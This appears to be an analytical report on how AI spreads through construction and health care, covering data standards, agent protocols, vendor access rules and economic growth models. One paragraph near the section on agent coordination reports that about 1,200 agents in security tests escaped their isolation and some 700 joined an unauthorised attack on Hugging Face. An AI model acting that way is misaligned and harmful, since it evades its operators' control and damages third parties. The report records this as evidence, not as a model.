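Figures for all businesses depend even more on the question asked. *From the firm- to the application-level* (Castellacci, 2026) cites research in which 7% of US firms say they use AI to produce goods or services, while 17% say they use it in at least one business function. Fortune reported in December 2026 that, according to the latest Census Bureau figures, a quarter of American businesses use AI, as do more than 60% of computing and publishing firms.

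A larger share of workers than of businesses use AI, partly because large firms employ so many workers. In a Gallup survey for the third quarter of 2026, 53% of American employees said they used AI at work at least a few times a year, and 16% said they used it every day. Most of these users therefore don't use it daily, much like the clinicians with scribes.

AI's effect on profits has grown less than its use. In McKinsey's *The state of AI in 2026*, 37% of companies reported any effect from AI on their operating profit, the same share as before. This would fit the early part of a J-curve, but it would also fit a lasting pattern of small savings, or competition that passes the savings on to customers.

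Some firms report much larger gains where they adapted a tool to their own data. Castellacci describes how the accounting and consulting firm KPMG bought an AI assistant that the software company SAP also sells to KPMG's competitors. KPMG connected it to 200,000 pages of its own documents about moving clients between software systems. Coding errors reportedly halved, and consultants reported saving about 90 minutes a day. These are a company's figures about its own project, so they deserve less trust than the scribe study's logs. But they illustrate how complementary investment could make an ordinary tool valuable without any change by partners, since most of the work was choosing documents for the assistant.

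Castellacci calls this kind of work *co-invention*, meaning that a firm finds a new use for technology it did not develop. The need for it may partly explain why some purely internal uses, such as summaries for nurses, are still uncommon. No vendor can do all of the work for a hospital, which has to decide what a nurse needs to know at the start of a shift, test whether the summaries include it, and change how shifts begin.

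We can't yet tell how common such projects are, because a single firm may use AI in dozens of ways and surveys usually record only whether it uses AI. Of the 44 recent studies of firms that Castellacci reviewed, only four recorded what the firms used AI for. Until more studies do this, researchers can't repeat the hospital comparison of tasks for the rest of the economy.

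## Can AI get around the coordination problem?

AI might get around the coordination problem in two ways. It could connect organisations that have never agreed on a standard, by translating their data, reading their documents or operating their software as a person would. Or firms that rely heavily on AI could do most of a job themselves, so that fewer organisations have to agree. The first is already happening and removes much of the work of converting and retyping data, but it does not give anyone permission to use the data, settle who pays for mistakes or supply facts that nobody recorded. The second exists mainly as an economic model.

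### From clinical letters to standard data

When a hospital changes a patient's dose of blood thinner, her family doctor may learn the new dose only from a letter. The doctor's system can store the letter but can't load the dose into the medication list. A large language model can read the letter and put the dose in the right FHIR field, so nobody has to type it.

In *Extracting Medical Information From Unstructured Clinical Text Using Large Language Models*, Eryılmaz, Arzideh and colleagues (2026) tried using a language model to extract medical information at University Hospital Essen in Germany, which writes about 140,000 discharge letters a year. They generated 75,000 artificial letters from the structured records of cancer patients, so they knew the right answers. They trained the model on most of the letters and tested it on the other 7,500. On a scale from 0 to 1 that penalises both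 missed and wrong entries, the model scored 0.99 for the names and doses of medicines and 0.94 for their codes.

Three dermatologists and a medical student also checked the model's output on 30 real letters. They marked an entry as correct only if every part of it was right, so a medicine needed the right name, dose and code. The model got 93.0% of medications right, 86.1% of tumour details, 78.9% of diagnoses and 61.3% of procedures. If errors are independent, a list of ten medicines has about a 48% chance of being entirely correct. Somebody still has to check the list, although that probably takes less time than typing it.

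Careful checking is slow, though. *Infherno* (2025) describes an AI agent (a program that carries out a series of steps on its own) that converts clinical notes into FHIR. The agent's developers compared its output with their own annotations item by item for only one model, because doing so took so much effort. In *Using a Diverse Test Suite to Assess Large Language Models*, leading models answered multiple-choice questions about FHIR well but did much worse at converting clinical notes into it.

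Another job is matching the columns in a hospital's own database to the fields in FHIR. Specialists usually do this by hand, which is expensive. *Evaluating Large Language Models for Standardizing Clinical Data* (Riquelme-Tornel, Costa del Amo and Martínez-Costa, 2026) tested models on 65 columns from an American hospital database. With the original tables and their descriptions, GPT-4o matched 80.6% of the columns correctly on average. When the researchers removed the table structure and used software to group related columns, it matched 73 to 77%. Most errors in the first test came from choosing the wrong field within the right part of the standard. For example, a model might put the time a patient entered intensive care in the field for the time they left.

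An accuracy of 80% is more useful here than for letters, because a specialist has to check the 65 matches only once and correct about 13 of them. Ordinary software can then convert every record in the database. Each new letter, by contrast, can bring new mistakes. GPT-4o dates from 2024 and current models are much stronger, so these results probably understate what AI can do now.

### Editing building models

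Published AI results on building models improved sharply within a few months of 2026, but much of the improvement came from a change in the test. In June, *BIM-Edit* (Nithyanantham, Kujat and colleagues, 2026) tested seven AI models on 324 instructions to create, change or delete things such as walls and doors in IFC files. It compared each result with a single correct file made by a person. The best model averaged 49.5 out of 100, and no model got more than 3.4% of the tasks fully right. The models were better at shapes than at relationships, so a new door might be in the right place but not attached to its wall.

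*Learning to Edit IFC Building Models* (Zhang, Luo and colleagues, November 2026) tested AI models on 1,990 editing tasks from 13 real projects. An edit passed if the file was still valid, the requested change had been made, everything that depended on it had been updated, and nothing else had changed. Kimi K3, a Chinese model, passed 88.0% of the tasks without special training. The researchers trained smaller models on Kimi K3's successful edits of artificial buildings, then rewarded them for passing the four checks. The best of these passed 91.8% of the tasks.

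Gemma 4 31B got 0.9% of the tasks fully right on the June test and 68.0% on the November test. The November researchers had given it ready-made tools for jobs such as moving the end of a wall, and they accepted any edit that met the requirements. One of the models they trained averaged 55 out of 100 on the June test, only a few points above the previous best. These scores don't measure how often a model's edits would fail on a contractor's own files, which the contractor would need to know before deciding whether to rely on it.

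Training helped most with changes that affect several objects, such as moving a wall, which should also move the boundaries of the rooms beside it. The best trained model passed all of these tasks. Among the untrained models, Kimi K3 passed 74% and the others passed at most 38%.

Some real IFC files don't record which walls enclose which rooms. Zhang and colleagues did not require the rooms to follow the wall in those files, so their success rates don't reflect this problem, which users would still have. A model could work out some of the missing links from the shapes, but not a door's fire rating.

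Both tests also involve editing one file rather than passing data between firms, so nobody had to decide which version of a door was the official one or whether the supplier could rely on it.

### A common protocol for agents

An agent that works across organisations also needs a way to connect to their systems. The Model Context Protocol (MCP), which the AI company Anthropic launched in November 2024, is a standard way for an AI application to find out what tools another system offers and to use them. Without it, developers would have to build a separate connection between each AI application and each system.

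MCP has spread faster than any of the older standards. Monthly downloads of its software kits rose from roughly 90 million in late 2025 to more than 700 million in November 2026, according to Faisal (2026), in *Anthropic's MCP Passes 700 Million Monthly Downloads*. Anthropic's *Bringing MCP 2026-07-28 to Claude* put the figure at over 400 million around July. Download counts exaggerate the number of users, because automated systems often download the same package again each time a developer builds a program. But actual use has grown too. In August 2026, agents used MCP tools through OpenAI 98 times as much as in January, according to the Agentic AI Foundation's *MCP Usage Surged as the Protocol Went Stateless* (2026).

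MCP's backers include fierce competitors. Anthropic's *Donating the Model Context Protocol and establishing the Agentic AI Foundation* announced that the company was handing MCP to a new body under the Linux Foundation, which looks after many open software projects. Anthropic, OpenAI and the payments company Block founded the new body, with support from Google, Microsoft and Amazon's cloud business, among others. The new body opened in December 2025 and had 305 member organisations by October 2026, including the Royal Bank of Canada (Agentic AI Foundation, 2026).

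MCP has the features that helped earlier standards spread. It covers very little, and one firm can benefit from it alone. Uber, for example, uses a language model to write the descriptions that agents need to use its more than 10,000 internal software services, and it did not have to wait for any other company to do so. But even Uber, an enthusiastic user, examines MCP connections from outside suppliers much more strictly than its own, according to the Agentic AI Foundation.

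MCP also standardizes only how systems connect. An architect's system could offer agents a tool called "get door width" without specifying whether it returns the width of the leaf or the frame. A good agent might notice the ambiguity and ask, which older converters could not do, but someone on the architect's side has to know the answer.

### Whose agents may come in

A vendor can support an open protocol and still restrict who uses its systems. Many large companies run their accounts, purchasing and stock on software from the German company SAP. In April 2026 SAP tightened its rules on the interfaces that other programs use to reach its software. Techzine's *SAP blocks external AI agents, Salesforce and ServiceNow don't* reports that external AI agents may not use these interfaces directly. SAP's chief customer officer said they had to go through Joule, SAP's own AI system. According to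 Forrester's *SAP Is Attempting To Become The Gatekeeper Of Enterprise AI*, a Microsoft agent that needs figures from a customer's ledger must get them through an SAP agent.

SAP has legitimate technical reasons for its new API policy. In slides for customers, SAP (2026) explained that AI traffic was growing several times faster than human use and caused sudden peaks that its interfaces could not absorb. It also warned of unapproved agents that get past security controls. SAP's German-speaking user group, DSAG, accepted that the security concerns were legitimate but worried that the policy would make planning harder for customers (*New SAP API Policy*, 2026).

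But SAP would also gain from lock-in. If every agent has to go through Joule, a customer has a reason to buy more AI from SAP. *SAP beefs up Business AI Platform and Joule* (Tredger, 2026) reports SAP's technology chief as saying that its agent gateway gives outside agents "full interoperability". SAP also joined the foundation behind MCP within days of its launch (Fempel, 2026, *SAP at the Agentic AI Foundation*). Neither rules out lock-in, because a gateway can be open to everyone on terms that favour its owner. Comparing the data, speed and prices that outside agents get with what Joule gets would be more informative.

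Vendors' policies differ. Salesforce, which sells software for managing customer relationships, opened its whole platform to outside agents in April 2026. It still requires those agents to follow its rules and forbids developers to disguise who is connecting.

Agents can also avoid the interfaces by using the same screens as employees. At a conference in 2026, Salesforce showed an agent entering new suppliers into SAP's software this way, according to *Bitka za uporabniško izkušnjo se seli na področje umetne inteligence* (2026), an article in the Slovenian computer magazine Monitor. Salesforce argued that it had broken no rules because the agent had not called the protected interfaces. Some experts thought Salesforce had plainly violated the spirit of SAP's policy, and others called it a grey area.

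AI's ability to operate software through the screen matters for construction and health care because it is the most general way to connect two systems. It works on any program a person can use, including old ones whose makers have no interest in standards. But a firm that relies on it could lose its connection whenever the vendor changes the screens or enforces its contract. American health software vendors have less freedom to shut others out, because of the law against information blocking.

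### Which obstacles would remain

AI helps most by reducing the cost of converting data between systems. If an agent can read whatever a partner sends, it matters much less that connecting 20 systems to one another would take 190 separate links. Small firms benefit too, since a door supplier can keep sending PDF quotes while the contractor's agent turns them into data. A project with ten firms then no longer needs all ten to be able to use the standard.

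AI also reduces the need for critical mass. In the earlier example, a shared standard cost a firm £20,000 a year and saved it £50,000 if all its partners used it. Suppose an AI tool costs £5,000 a year and saves £35,000 of the same retyping and mistakes, whatever the partners do. A firm that buys the tool by itself is £30,000 a year better off, the same gain it would have made if everyone had adopted the standard. The standard could now save it only the remaining £15,000, so it has no reason to pay £20,000 for it. AI can therefore solve much of the problem while preventing the standard from spreading. Whether that is a good result depends on what causes the remaining £15,000 of losses, which could be a little extra typing or a mistake such as fitting the wrong fire door.

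Cheaper data entry helps a lot where one firm pays for it and another benefits. If AI cuts the architect's cost of entering maintenance data from £6,000 to £500, the owner can easily pay it, and some architects might include it for free. But the information has to exist somewhere. AI can copy a fire rating from the specification into the model, but it can't identify which hinge the fitter used unless somebody noted or photographed it.

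AI also can't decide what information an owner wants, and many British clients never decided this for themselves. An AI tool can draft the owner's information requirements in a minute, but if clients use it to produce longer documents that they still don't read, it will make it easier for them to adopt the standard on paper without changing how they work.

AI can help temporary teams test more quickly whether their files open and match. It helps less with agreeing terms, the other part of the set-up. Two firms that use AI to exchange data still have to settle what each may do with the other's information and who pays if it is wrong.

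AI may make liability harder to settle. Suppose an AI agent reads a 60-minute fire rating as 30 minutes, and the supplier makes the wrong doors. The architect's file was correct, the contractor never saw the mistake, and the AI company's terms probably limit what it will pay. Similarly, a doctor may still be blamed if an AI summary of a long patient record leaves out a warning.

Some organisations are also reluctant to share. A hospital that fears losing patients to a rival has no new reason to send their records just because AI makes sending them easier. But the hospital can no longer plausibly claim that converting the records is too difficult, which might help regulators tell unwilling organisations from those that were only badly equipped.

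### One firm in place of the chain

The second route would avoid many of these problems, because a firm needs no permission to use its own data and cannot sue itself. Economists have long asked why one giant firm does not employ everybody if working inside one firm is so convenient. A common answer is that large organisations are hard to coordinate. In *Organizing Intelligence* (2026), Google DeepMind researchers Imas, Koh and Legg ask what would happen if AI agents did not have that difficulty.

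Their model separates two kinds of ability. *Competence* is how well a firm's members do the work itself, and it sets the level of output per worker. *Coordination* is how well they work with one another, and it determines what happens to output per worker as the firm grows. In their worked example, a firm with *m* workers, competence *L* and average coordination *y* has

output per worker = *L* × e^(1.75*m*/(1 + *m*)) × (1 + *m*)^(*y* − 1)

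The middle term is the gain from dividing up the work. It rises quickly while the firm is small and then levels off. The last term is the net effect of having more colleagues, who can build on one another's work but also take up one another's attention. If *y* is below 1, this term shrinks as the firm grows.

Adding a worker raises output per worker as long as 1.75/(1 + *m*) is greater than 1 − *y*. The best size for a firm is therefore

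*m** = 1.75/(1 − *y*) − 1

If *y* is 0.75, then 1.75/0.25 is 7, and the best firm has six workers. In the example, a person working alone produces 3.6 units, each member of a team of six produces 5.0, and each member of a team of twelve produces 4.8, so twelve people produce more as two firms of six than as one firm.

The formula gives much larger firms as coordination approaches 1.

| Coordination (*y*) | Best number of workers |
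|---|---|
| 0.75 | 6 |
| 0.90 | 16 or 17 |
| 0.95 | 34 |
| 0.99 | 174 |
| 1 or more | No limit |

Once *y* reaches 1, a firm's output per worker no longer falls as it grows. Above 1, output per worker rises without limit as the firm expands, and in a large enough market one giant AI firm takes over. Smaller markets can still support firms that employ people.

The formula for the best firm size does not include competence. If AI agents became ten times better at designing buildings but coordinated no better than people do, AI firms would produce ten times as much per agent and still work best with about seven agents. Imas and colleagues use this to explain how AI can improve so quickly at individual tasks while the economy changes little.

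However, AI firms don't have to be large to replace human ones. In one variant, the AI is moderately good at both tasks that the human specialists divide between them. As its coordination improves past about 0.85, AI-only firms become cheaper than human-only firms, and the number of human specialists with work drops suddenly from twelve to zero. In construction, a small firm whose agents can draw a building, price it and order its parts would not need to exchange data with a separate architect and estimator.

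Imas and colleagues stress that these scenarios follow from the model's assumptions and are not forecasts. They call the formula "a little 'ad hoc'", and the 1.75 is illustrative. The best size of six is close to the average of about four employees in a British construction firm, but this doesn't confirm the model, because many successful firms employ thousands.

The model does not apply directly to construction, because each firm in it makes and sells a finished product. It has no architects who sign contracts with builders and no chain of suppliers. It can show when large AI firms would beat small ones, but not how a firm would take over work that 30 others now share.

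### How well agents work together

Imas and colleagues argue that today's AI agents coordinate poorly. They cite 2025 research in which multi-agent systems failed on 41 to 87% of tasks, often because agents misunderstood one another or lost information when they handed work over. In other tests, adding agents lowered performance by 39 to 70% on planning tasks where each step depends on the last. In 2026 research, adding agents brought roughly half the gain of letting a single agent reason for longer. The OpenAI researcher Noam Brown said in September 2026 that coordination between agents accounted for less than 10% of recent breakthroughs. Agents in training tended to work separately instead of dividing up the job.

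Imas and colleagues' most striking example can support either side. During security tests in July 2026, about 1,200 agents that were supposed to be isolated from one another found a way to communicate. They exchanged 70,000 messages, many based on false beliefs about how the test was scored, and about 700 joined an unauthorised attack on the AI company Hugging Face. Their operator had lost control of them, which no business would want. But the 700 agents had also organised themselves around a shared goal without being told to, which is hard to reconcile with the idea that agents can't coordinate.

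Teams of agents would probably coordinate better where a program can check each piece of work before the next agent relies on it. Zhang and colleagues' four checks do some of this for building models, although their agents worked alone. No program can yet check whether a whole building design will satisfy the client, the planning authority and the people who install the doors.

The model's coordination score is hard to connect to any of this evidence. Imas and colleagues leave open whether and when agents will score above 1, and the same team of agents might do so on one kind of work but score far below 1 on a hospital's discharge process.

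### Katerra

One construction company has already tried to bring the whole chain in-house. Katerra, which started in California in 2015, set out to design apartment buildings, make their parts in its own factories and put the buildings up with its own crews. It bought architecture firms and contractors, and built factories for wall panels, structural timber and other parts. Investors put in about $2 billion, and the largest was the Japanese group SoftBank. Katerra filed for bankruptcy in June 2021.

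Katerra blamed the pandemic, its former lender's insolvency, and its resulting inability to get bonds, which guarantee that a contractor will finish a job. These surely contributed, but the company had begun closing its first factory, in Phoenix, before the pandemic. Former staff and customers also described delays and cost overruns.

Common ownership should have removed several obstacles to sharing data. Katerra could order its architects to fill in the door data that its factories needed, whoever benefited, and its designers did not have to fear lawsuits from its builders. But the firms it bought had their own methods, and Katerra had to get them to work together while also designing new products and opening factories. In Imas and colleagues' terms, Katerra greatly increased *m* but did little to raise *y*.

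Factories created a different problem, because a factory costs much the same whether or not it is busy. Katerra therefore needed a steady flow of similar buildings, but construction orders rise and fall sharply and customers want different things on different sites. When orders fall, a contractor with few employees can hire fewer subcontractors. Fragmentation protects construction firms from these swings, which is one reason it lasts.

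AI would change the first problem more than the second. A new firm could use agents for design, pricing, purchasing and scheduling, all using the same data and the same definition of "width". It would not have to buy a dozen companies and persuade their staff to change. It could also rent computing power by the hour and use less when orders fell, which it could not do with a timber plant.

Much would stay the same outside the office. The firm would still need people to dig foundations and hang doors, and unless it employed them all, it would still have to deal with subcontractors. Building inspectors, lenders and bond issuers would still set their own requirements. An integrated newcomer in health care would have even less freedom, because it would need licensed clinicians, contracts with insurers, and patients whose past records are in other organisations' systems.

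A firm that integrated only the office work would be a more modest version of Katerra and much cheaper to start. Katerra spent about $2 billion on one attempt. If AI lets a few dozen people try something similar for a few million dollars, investors can fund many attempts and afford for most of them to fail.

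## How much do slow industries lower forecasts of AI's economic impact?

A few slow industries can lower forecasts of AI's economic impact a lot. Suppose AI raises output tenfold over ten years in four-fifths of the economy, while the other fifth, including construction and health care, produces no more than before. Under one common assumption about how people spend their money, total output would rise to about 3.6 times its starting level instead of ten times, and growth would average 14% a year instead of 26%. The size of the effect depends mostly on how long those industries stay slow and how easily people can do without what they produce, and forecasters disagree about both.

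### The dispute over diffusion

The best-known case for slow diffusion is *AI as Normal Technology*, by the computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, which the Knight First Amendment Institute published in April 2025. They class AI with electricity and the internet, which took decades to transform economies. They argue that AI does good or harm mainly when people deploy it rather than when developers improve it, so its effects would come slowly even if research sped up enormously.

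Narayanan and Kapoor looked at about 50 ways organisations use machine learning to make decisions about individuals, such as predicting crime or insurance risk. Most still relied on decades-old statistical methods, and safety was a major reason. Epic's tool for predicting sepsis, for example, did well in internal tests but missed two-thirds of cases in hospitals. Narayanan and Kapoor also pointed out that 40% of American adults had used generative AI by August 2024, but that it accounted for only 0.5 to 3.5% of working hours.

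The AI Futures Project, a forecasting group known for the scenario *AI 2027*, replies to these arguments in *AI As Profoundly Abnormal Technology*. Its members think that Narayanan and Kapoor looked only at the most cautious adopters, when the most aggressive ones will set the pace. A doctor can type a treatment plan into ChatGPT without asking a hospital committee, and in one study 76% of doctors had used it for clinical decisions.

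The group also thinks three adopters matter far more than the rest: AI companies, the government and the military. It expects AI companies to automate their own research and reach superintelligence, which could then remove other obstacles, for instance by influencing bureaucracies to cut red tape. It accepts that industrial uses face more barriers, especially where firms have to build robots and refit factories, but thinks these can be overcome.

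Both sides expect AI to keep improving quickly. Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan (2026), in *The missing quadrant in responses to AI*, call advanced AI transformative, but argue that people and organisations will change more slowly than the technology. In their example, AI may find new drugs much faster, but each drug still needs clinical trials that take years. They think researchers should ask how to make the trials faster, instead of ignoring them or treating them as fixed.

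The podcaster Dwarkesh Patel has moved the other way. Earlier in 2026 he thought superintelligence was at least most of a decade away. In *The avalanche that hit math is coming for AI development* (Patel, 2026), he now expects AI to match the best experts in every field by 2030, largely because of how fast it advanced in mathematics. Two weeks later, in *AI researchers debate what we should do next* (Patel, 2026), he hosted a discussion between Ege Erdil of Google DeepMind and Daniel Kokotajlo of the AI Futures Project. Erdil put the chance that AI would surpass every human expert before 2029 through an intelligence explosion, in which AI rapidly improves itself, at around 20%, while Kokotajlo put it above 50%. Erdil's median date for full automation is 2040.

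### What the BIM and health record evidence can settle

The history of BIM and health records is relevant to what happens after AI matches the best researchers, when other organisations try to use what AI companies have built. It doesn't help predict when AI will reach that level, because an AI company can automate its own research even if door suppliers never use IFC files. Erdil and Kokotajlo disagree mainly about whether AI can keep improving itself quickly on a fixed supply of computing power, and the history of these standards isn't evidence for either side.

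The evidence partly supports the claim that aggressive adopters set the pace. Eager hospitals took up AI scribes without waiting for others, and shipping lines bypassed ports that resisted containers. But when a job needs many organisations, the most reluctant one can set the pace. An eager contractor can't deliver a complete building model if its subcontractors don't take part, and an eager hospital can't make a nursing home load its records.

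The claim that diffusion takes decades describes the exchange of health records fairly well, but not the spread of generative AI, which about three-quarters of American hospitals had within three years. The dispute is partly about what to count, though, because Narayanan and Kapoor could reply that having AI is not the same as relying on it. The scribe data support them, since only 7% of the clinicians studied are known to have used a scribe in at least half of their visits.

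History is least useful for predicting whether AI will solve its own deployment problems, because current AI can read letters from a partner and fill in the partner's forms, which EHRs could not do, though it can't settle questions of permission and liability. If AI is removing the obstacles to exchanging records, the share of hospitals that load outside records without retyping, which has been flat since 2022, should start to rise again, and clinicians should use outside records more often.

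### A fast train and a slow walk

If a trip takes one hour on foot and four hours by train, a train ten times as fast would cut the total from five hours to an hour and 24 minutes, making the trip about 3.6 times as fast. Even an instantaneous train could make the trip only five times as fast, because the walk would still take an hour. Economists would call the walk a *weak link*, an input that limits the total because other inputs cannot easily replace it.

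Economic output follows the same arithmetic under one assumption about how easily people replace the products of slow industries with those of fast ones. The *elasticity of substitution* measures this. Suppose software becomes 10% cheaper relative to building work. If the elasticity is 1, people buy about 10% more software relative to building work, and each keeps the same share of spending. If it is one half, they buy only about 5% more, so building work takes a larger share of spending even though the amount of building has not increased.

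Let *s* be the slow industries' share of spending at the start, and suppose that their output stays the same while output everywhere else rises *g* times. For an elasticity σ below 1, total output then rises by a factor of

(*s* + (1 − *s*) × *g*^(−*r*))^(−1/*r*), where *r* = (1 − σ)/σ

At an elasticity of one half, *r* is 1 and the formula shortens to

1/(*s* + (1 − *s*)/*g*)

With *s* = 0.2 and *g* = 10, the formula gives 1/(0.2 + 0.08), or about 3.6, as with the train. As *g* grows, the second term approaches zero, so output can never exceed 1/0.2 = 5 times its original level, however capable AI becomes. A fifth of the economy is slightly more than Americans spend on health care. At an elasticity of 1, the formula becomes *g*^(1 − *s*), which gives 10^0.8, or about 6.3, and output has no ceiling as *g* grows.

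| Elasticity of substitution | Rise in total output after a tenfold gain in the other 80% | Ceiling |
|---|---|---|
| 0.3 | 2.0 times | 2.0 times |
| 0.5 | 3.6 times | 5 times |
| 0.75 | 5.4 times | 125 times |
| 1 | 6.3 times | None |

The elasticity matters much more for large gains than for small ones. If AI raised output in the fast industries by 10%, total output would rise by 7.7% to 7.9% at any elasticity in the table, so a forecaster who expects modest gains over the next few years can mostly ignore it. The choice of elasticity greatly affects the forecast when AI makes some industries ten or a hundred times as productive, which is the case that people worried about transformative AI care about.

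The ceiling also depends on the assumption that nobody changes jobs. If labour were the only input and people could move freely from fast industries to slow ones, a tenfold gain at an elasticity of one half would multiply total output by 4.9 instead of 3.6, and the ceiling would be 25 instead of 5. About 44% of workers would then be in the slow industries, up from 20%. But accountants can't quickly retrain as electricians or nurses, so some of the extra output would arrive years later.

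### What economists know about the elasticity

Jones and Tonetti (2026), in *Past Automation and Future A.I.*, use an elasticity of substitution of 0.3 between the tasks that make up the economy. They base this mainly on research into how easily firms replace workers with machines. A meta-analysis of such studies found an average elasticity of 0.3, and more recent estimates range from 0.4 to 0.7. Jones and Tonetti argue that the elasticity between tasks must be lower than these figures, because firms replace workers partly by giving whole tasks to machines, which raises the measured elasticity between workers and machines.

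The paper also covers computers. The share of American business income that went to computers rose from about 3.7% to 4.3% in the late 1990s. Computing power then grew enormously, but its price fell even faster, so the share has dropped to about 3%. The share falls like this when the elasticity is below 1, because people do not buy enough extra computing to make up for the lower price.

This evidence is good reason to think the elasticity is below 1, but it does not show how far below 1 it is for construction or health care. That depends on how willing people are to accept more software and entertainment instead of a house or a hip operation, which is a different question from how readily a firm replaces a clerk with a computer. The elasticity can also change, and each new substitute for a slow industry's output shrinks the slow share. For example, video calls replaced some business travel,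 and AI that helps people manage diabetes at home could replace some hospital stays.

Jones and Tonetti use their elasticity to calculate how much output would rise if AI did some tasks in unlimited amounts and nothing else changed. Software is about 2% of the American economy, and unlimited free software would raise output by less than 1% at an elasticity of 0.3 and by about 2% at 0.5. Work done mainly with the mind is about a third of the economy. Automating all of it would raise output by 19% at an elasticity of 0.3 (their draft rounds this to 18%) and by 50% at 0.5, and would more than triple output at 0.75.

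These calculations are useful warnings, but they rest on the strong assumption that nothing else changes. An economy with unlimited engineers and managers would presumably use some of them to design better robots and reorganise building sites, so the 19% is a poor forecast of the economy ten years later.

### Adding time

So far, we have assumed that the slow industries stay slow permanently. The table instead gives them the same tenfold gain after a delay of 10 or 15 years, roughly how long the faster and slower shared standards took to come into broad use. In each case, the fast industries' output rises tenfold over the first ten years, and the slow industries' output does the same over the ten years after their delay ends. The elasticity is one half, and there is no other source of growth.

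| Average growth per year | No delay | 10-year delay | 15-year delay |
|---|---|---|---|
| Years 1–5 | 26% | 17% | 17% |
| Years 6–10 | 26% | 10% | 10% |
| Years 11–15 | 0% | 14% | 0% |
| Years 16–20 | 0% | 7% | 14% |
| Years 21–25 | 0% | 0% | 7% |
| Total rise in output after 25 years | 10 times | 10 times | 10 times |

The delay changes growth in every period but not the final level of output. With the 15-year delay, an economist looking at years 11 to 15 would see no growth and might conclude that AI would add nothing more, although output was about to rise by a further factor of 2.8. At an elasticity of 0.3, growth over the first ten years would average only about 7% a year.

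By year 10, the slow industries' share of spending would have risen from 20% to about 71%, even though their output hadn't grown. Contractors and hospitals would then have far more to gain from finding a way to use AI than they do now, and so would outsiders who wanted to replace them. Governments would also face strong pressure to change the rules, because building and medicine would take most of people's income. A fixed delay therefore probably becomes less realistic the further ahead the fast industries get.

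However, the gain may never arrive in full. British BIM use has been flat since 2018, and many clients still don't ask for the data that would save them money after handover. If output in the slow industries only doubled, total output would end up 5.6 times as high instead of ten times. A forecaster therefore needs to estimate both how late the gain will come in each slow industry and how much of it will come.

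### Growth forecasts and their dates

Jones and Tonetti also built a model in which automation takes time but speeds itself up, because richer economies do more research and research leads to more automation. They based it on American data since 1950. Over that period, machines improved at least three percentage points a year faster than people did at the tasks each performed, and most productivity growth came from moving more tasks to machines. They calculate that if American businesses had stopped automating new tasks in 1950, 87% of the productivity growth up to 2023 would not have happened.

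These estimates depend on how many tasks firms automated each year, which no official statistic records. Jones and Tonetti used ChatGPT's Deep Research tool to estimate that number, a step they call "heroic". They also warn that the paper is preliminary and its numbers may change.

The model's forecasts depend heavily on how fast machines improve. If AI continues the pattern of American business as a whole, growth rises from 2% a year to only 2.5% by 2075, and by 2060 people are about 13% richer than they would have been at a steady 2%. If AI makes the whole economy behave like the computer industry, growth passes 6% by 2030 and reaches nearly 10% by 2040. It then keeps accelerating until income in the model becomes infinite before 2060, by which point the model no longer describes a possible economy.

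Even the fast scenario can end in slow growth. If people always have to do 3% of tasks, growth eventually falls to the rate at which people get better at them, which Jones and Tonetti assume is 0.5% a year. This limit has little effect on growth for decades. In the business-as-usual scenario, the paths with and without such tasks are almost identical for the next 75 years, so nobody could tell from growth figures alone which one the economy was on.

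Jones (2026), in *A.I. and Our Economic Future*, likewise argues that the large gains will not come until the vast majority of weak links are gone. His main historical evidence is that American income per person has grown by about 2% a year for 150 years, through electrification, the car, antibiotics and the internet. A modern desktop is roughly 100 million times as powerful as the best computers of the early 1970s, but its user is not 100 million times as productive. The managing editor of the journal that published Jones's article concludes that AI's effect on growth will probably be modest for a decade or two (Conversable Economist, *Growth effects of AI modest for a decade or two at least*, 2026).

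The 2% record is strong evidence about technologies that automate some tasks and leave the rest to people. It is much weaker evidence about a technology that might do nearly all tasks, because no such technology has existed. In Jones and Tonetti's own model, growth explodes when the last weak links disappear, so the historical record is a good guide only until then. *Why Economists and AI optimists talk past each other* (Coey, 2026) attributes most of the gap between the two camps to how seriously each takes weak links.

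Critics also dispute when automation will happen. Bayesian Investor's *Weak links and limits to economic growth* (2026) argues that it will come earlier than Jones allows, and that growth will be at least 30% a year by 2040. The fastest scenario the blogger was responding to had 13% growth by then, compared with just under 10% in the March draft. Since one research project produced both the 13% and the 10% figures from broadly the same idea, forecasters should not put much weight on either.

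Weak links have little to do with economists' disagreement about AI's impact over the next few years. Jones and Tonetti cite one estimate that AI will add less than 0.1 percentage points a year to productivity growth over a decade, and a reply that puts the figure at 0.7 points. The estimates differ because the two studies use different empirical inputs, and both gains are far too small for the elasticity of substitution to matter.

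Patel (2026), in *Responding to objections to recursive self-improvement*, forecasts what AI will be able to do, not how much the economy will produce, so his forecast does not necessarily conflict with the others. He grants that current AI is worse than people at almost everything, and that information technology is only about 1% of the economy, but he expects narrow progress in AI research to produce much more general AI within about a year. If he is right, the slow share will shrink, because AI will be able to do more of the work. But a better AI would still need a building inspector's approval and a supplier willing to accept its orders, so even if superintelligence arrives in 2030, the growth may come later.

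*Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis*, a RAND review (Sarma, Bhatt and colleagues, 2026), describes a large survey in which AI researchers' median date for machines that outperform people at every task was 2047. Their median date for the full automation of labour, which also requires firms to deploy the machines, was 2116. The gap is 69 years, more than twice as long as the construction industry has been working on IFC. Slow adoption probably accounts for only part of it, and the wording of the question alone can move the answers by 10 to 15 years.

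No forecast of AI's spread has a track record good enough to settle the question. Sarma and colleagues found that independent researchers had not systematically tried to reproduce the influential forecasting models or test their assumptions. They also think the debate about diffusion may be harder to settle than debates about AI's capabilities. Rapid uptake with little effect on national productivity is consistent with both a slow technology and the early years of a fast one. They suggest that resolving the debate may require much more capable systems or a better theory of what it takes to overcome organisational friction.

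### A procedure for forecasters

A forecaster can still do better than choosing one growth rate for the whole economy, ideally by starting with tasks instead of industries, because AI can spread quickly to some tasks in a hospital and slowly to others. When a patient is discharged, AI can draft the doctor's letter straight away. Using AI to plan beds around the discharge requires several departments to change their routines, and getting the new dose of blood thinner into a nursing home's records requires another organisation to act. Driving the patient home requires a driver or a self-driving vehicle. Self-driving vehicles may also come late, but for reasons unrelated to coordination, so the forecaster should estimate that delay separately.

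Each group of tasks then gets a range of delays, counted from when AI can do the tasks reliably. For tasks that one person can hand to AI, 3 to 7 years is a reasonable range, because organisations buy such tools within about three years but their staff take longer to rely on them. The delay might be 5 to 12 years for tasks that require one organisation to reorganise, since most American hospitals installed a basic EHR within about five years of the subsidies, but the gains were still modest several years later. Where several organisations have to agree, the range is 7 to 10 years for a narrow agreement and 15 to 25 for one that changes everybody's work. These ranges are judgements from a handful of cases, and a careful forecaster would widen them.

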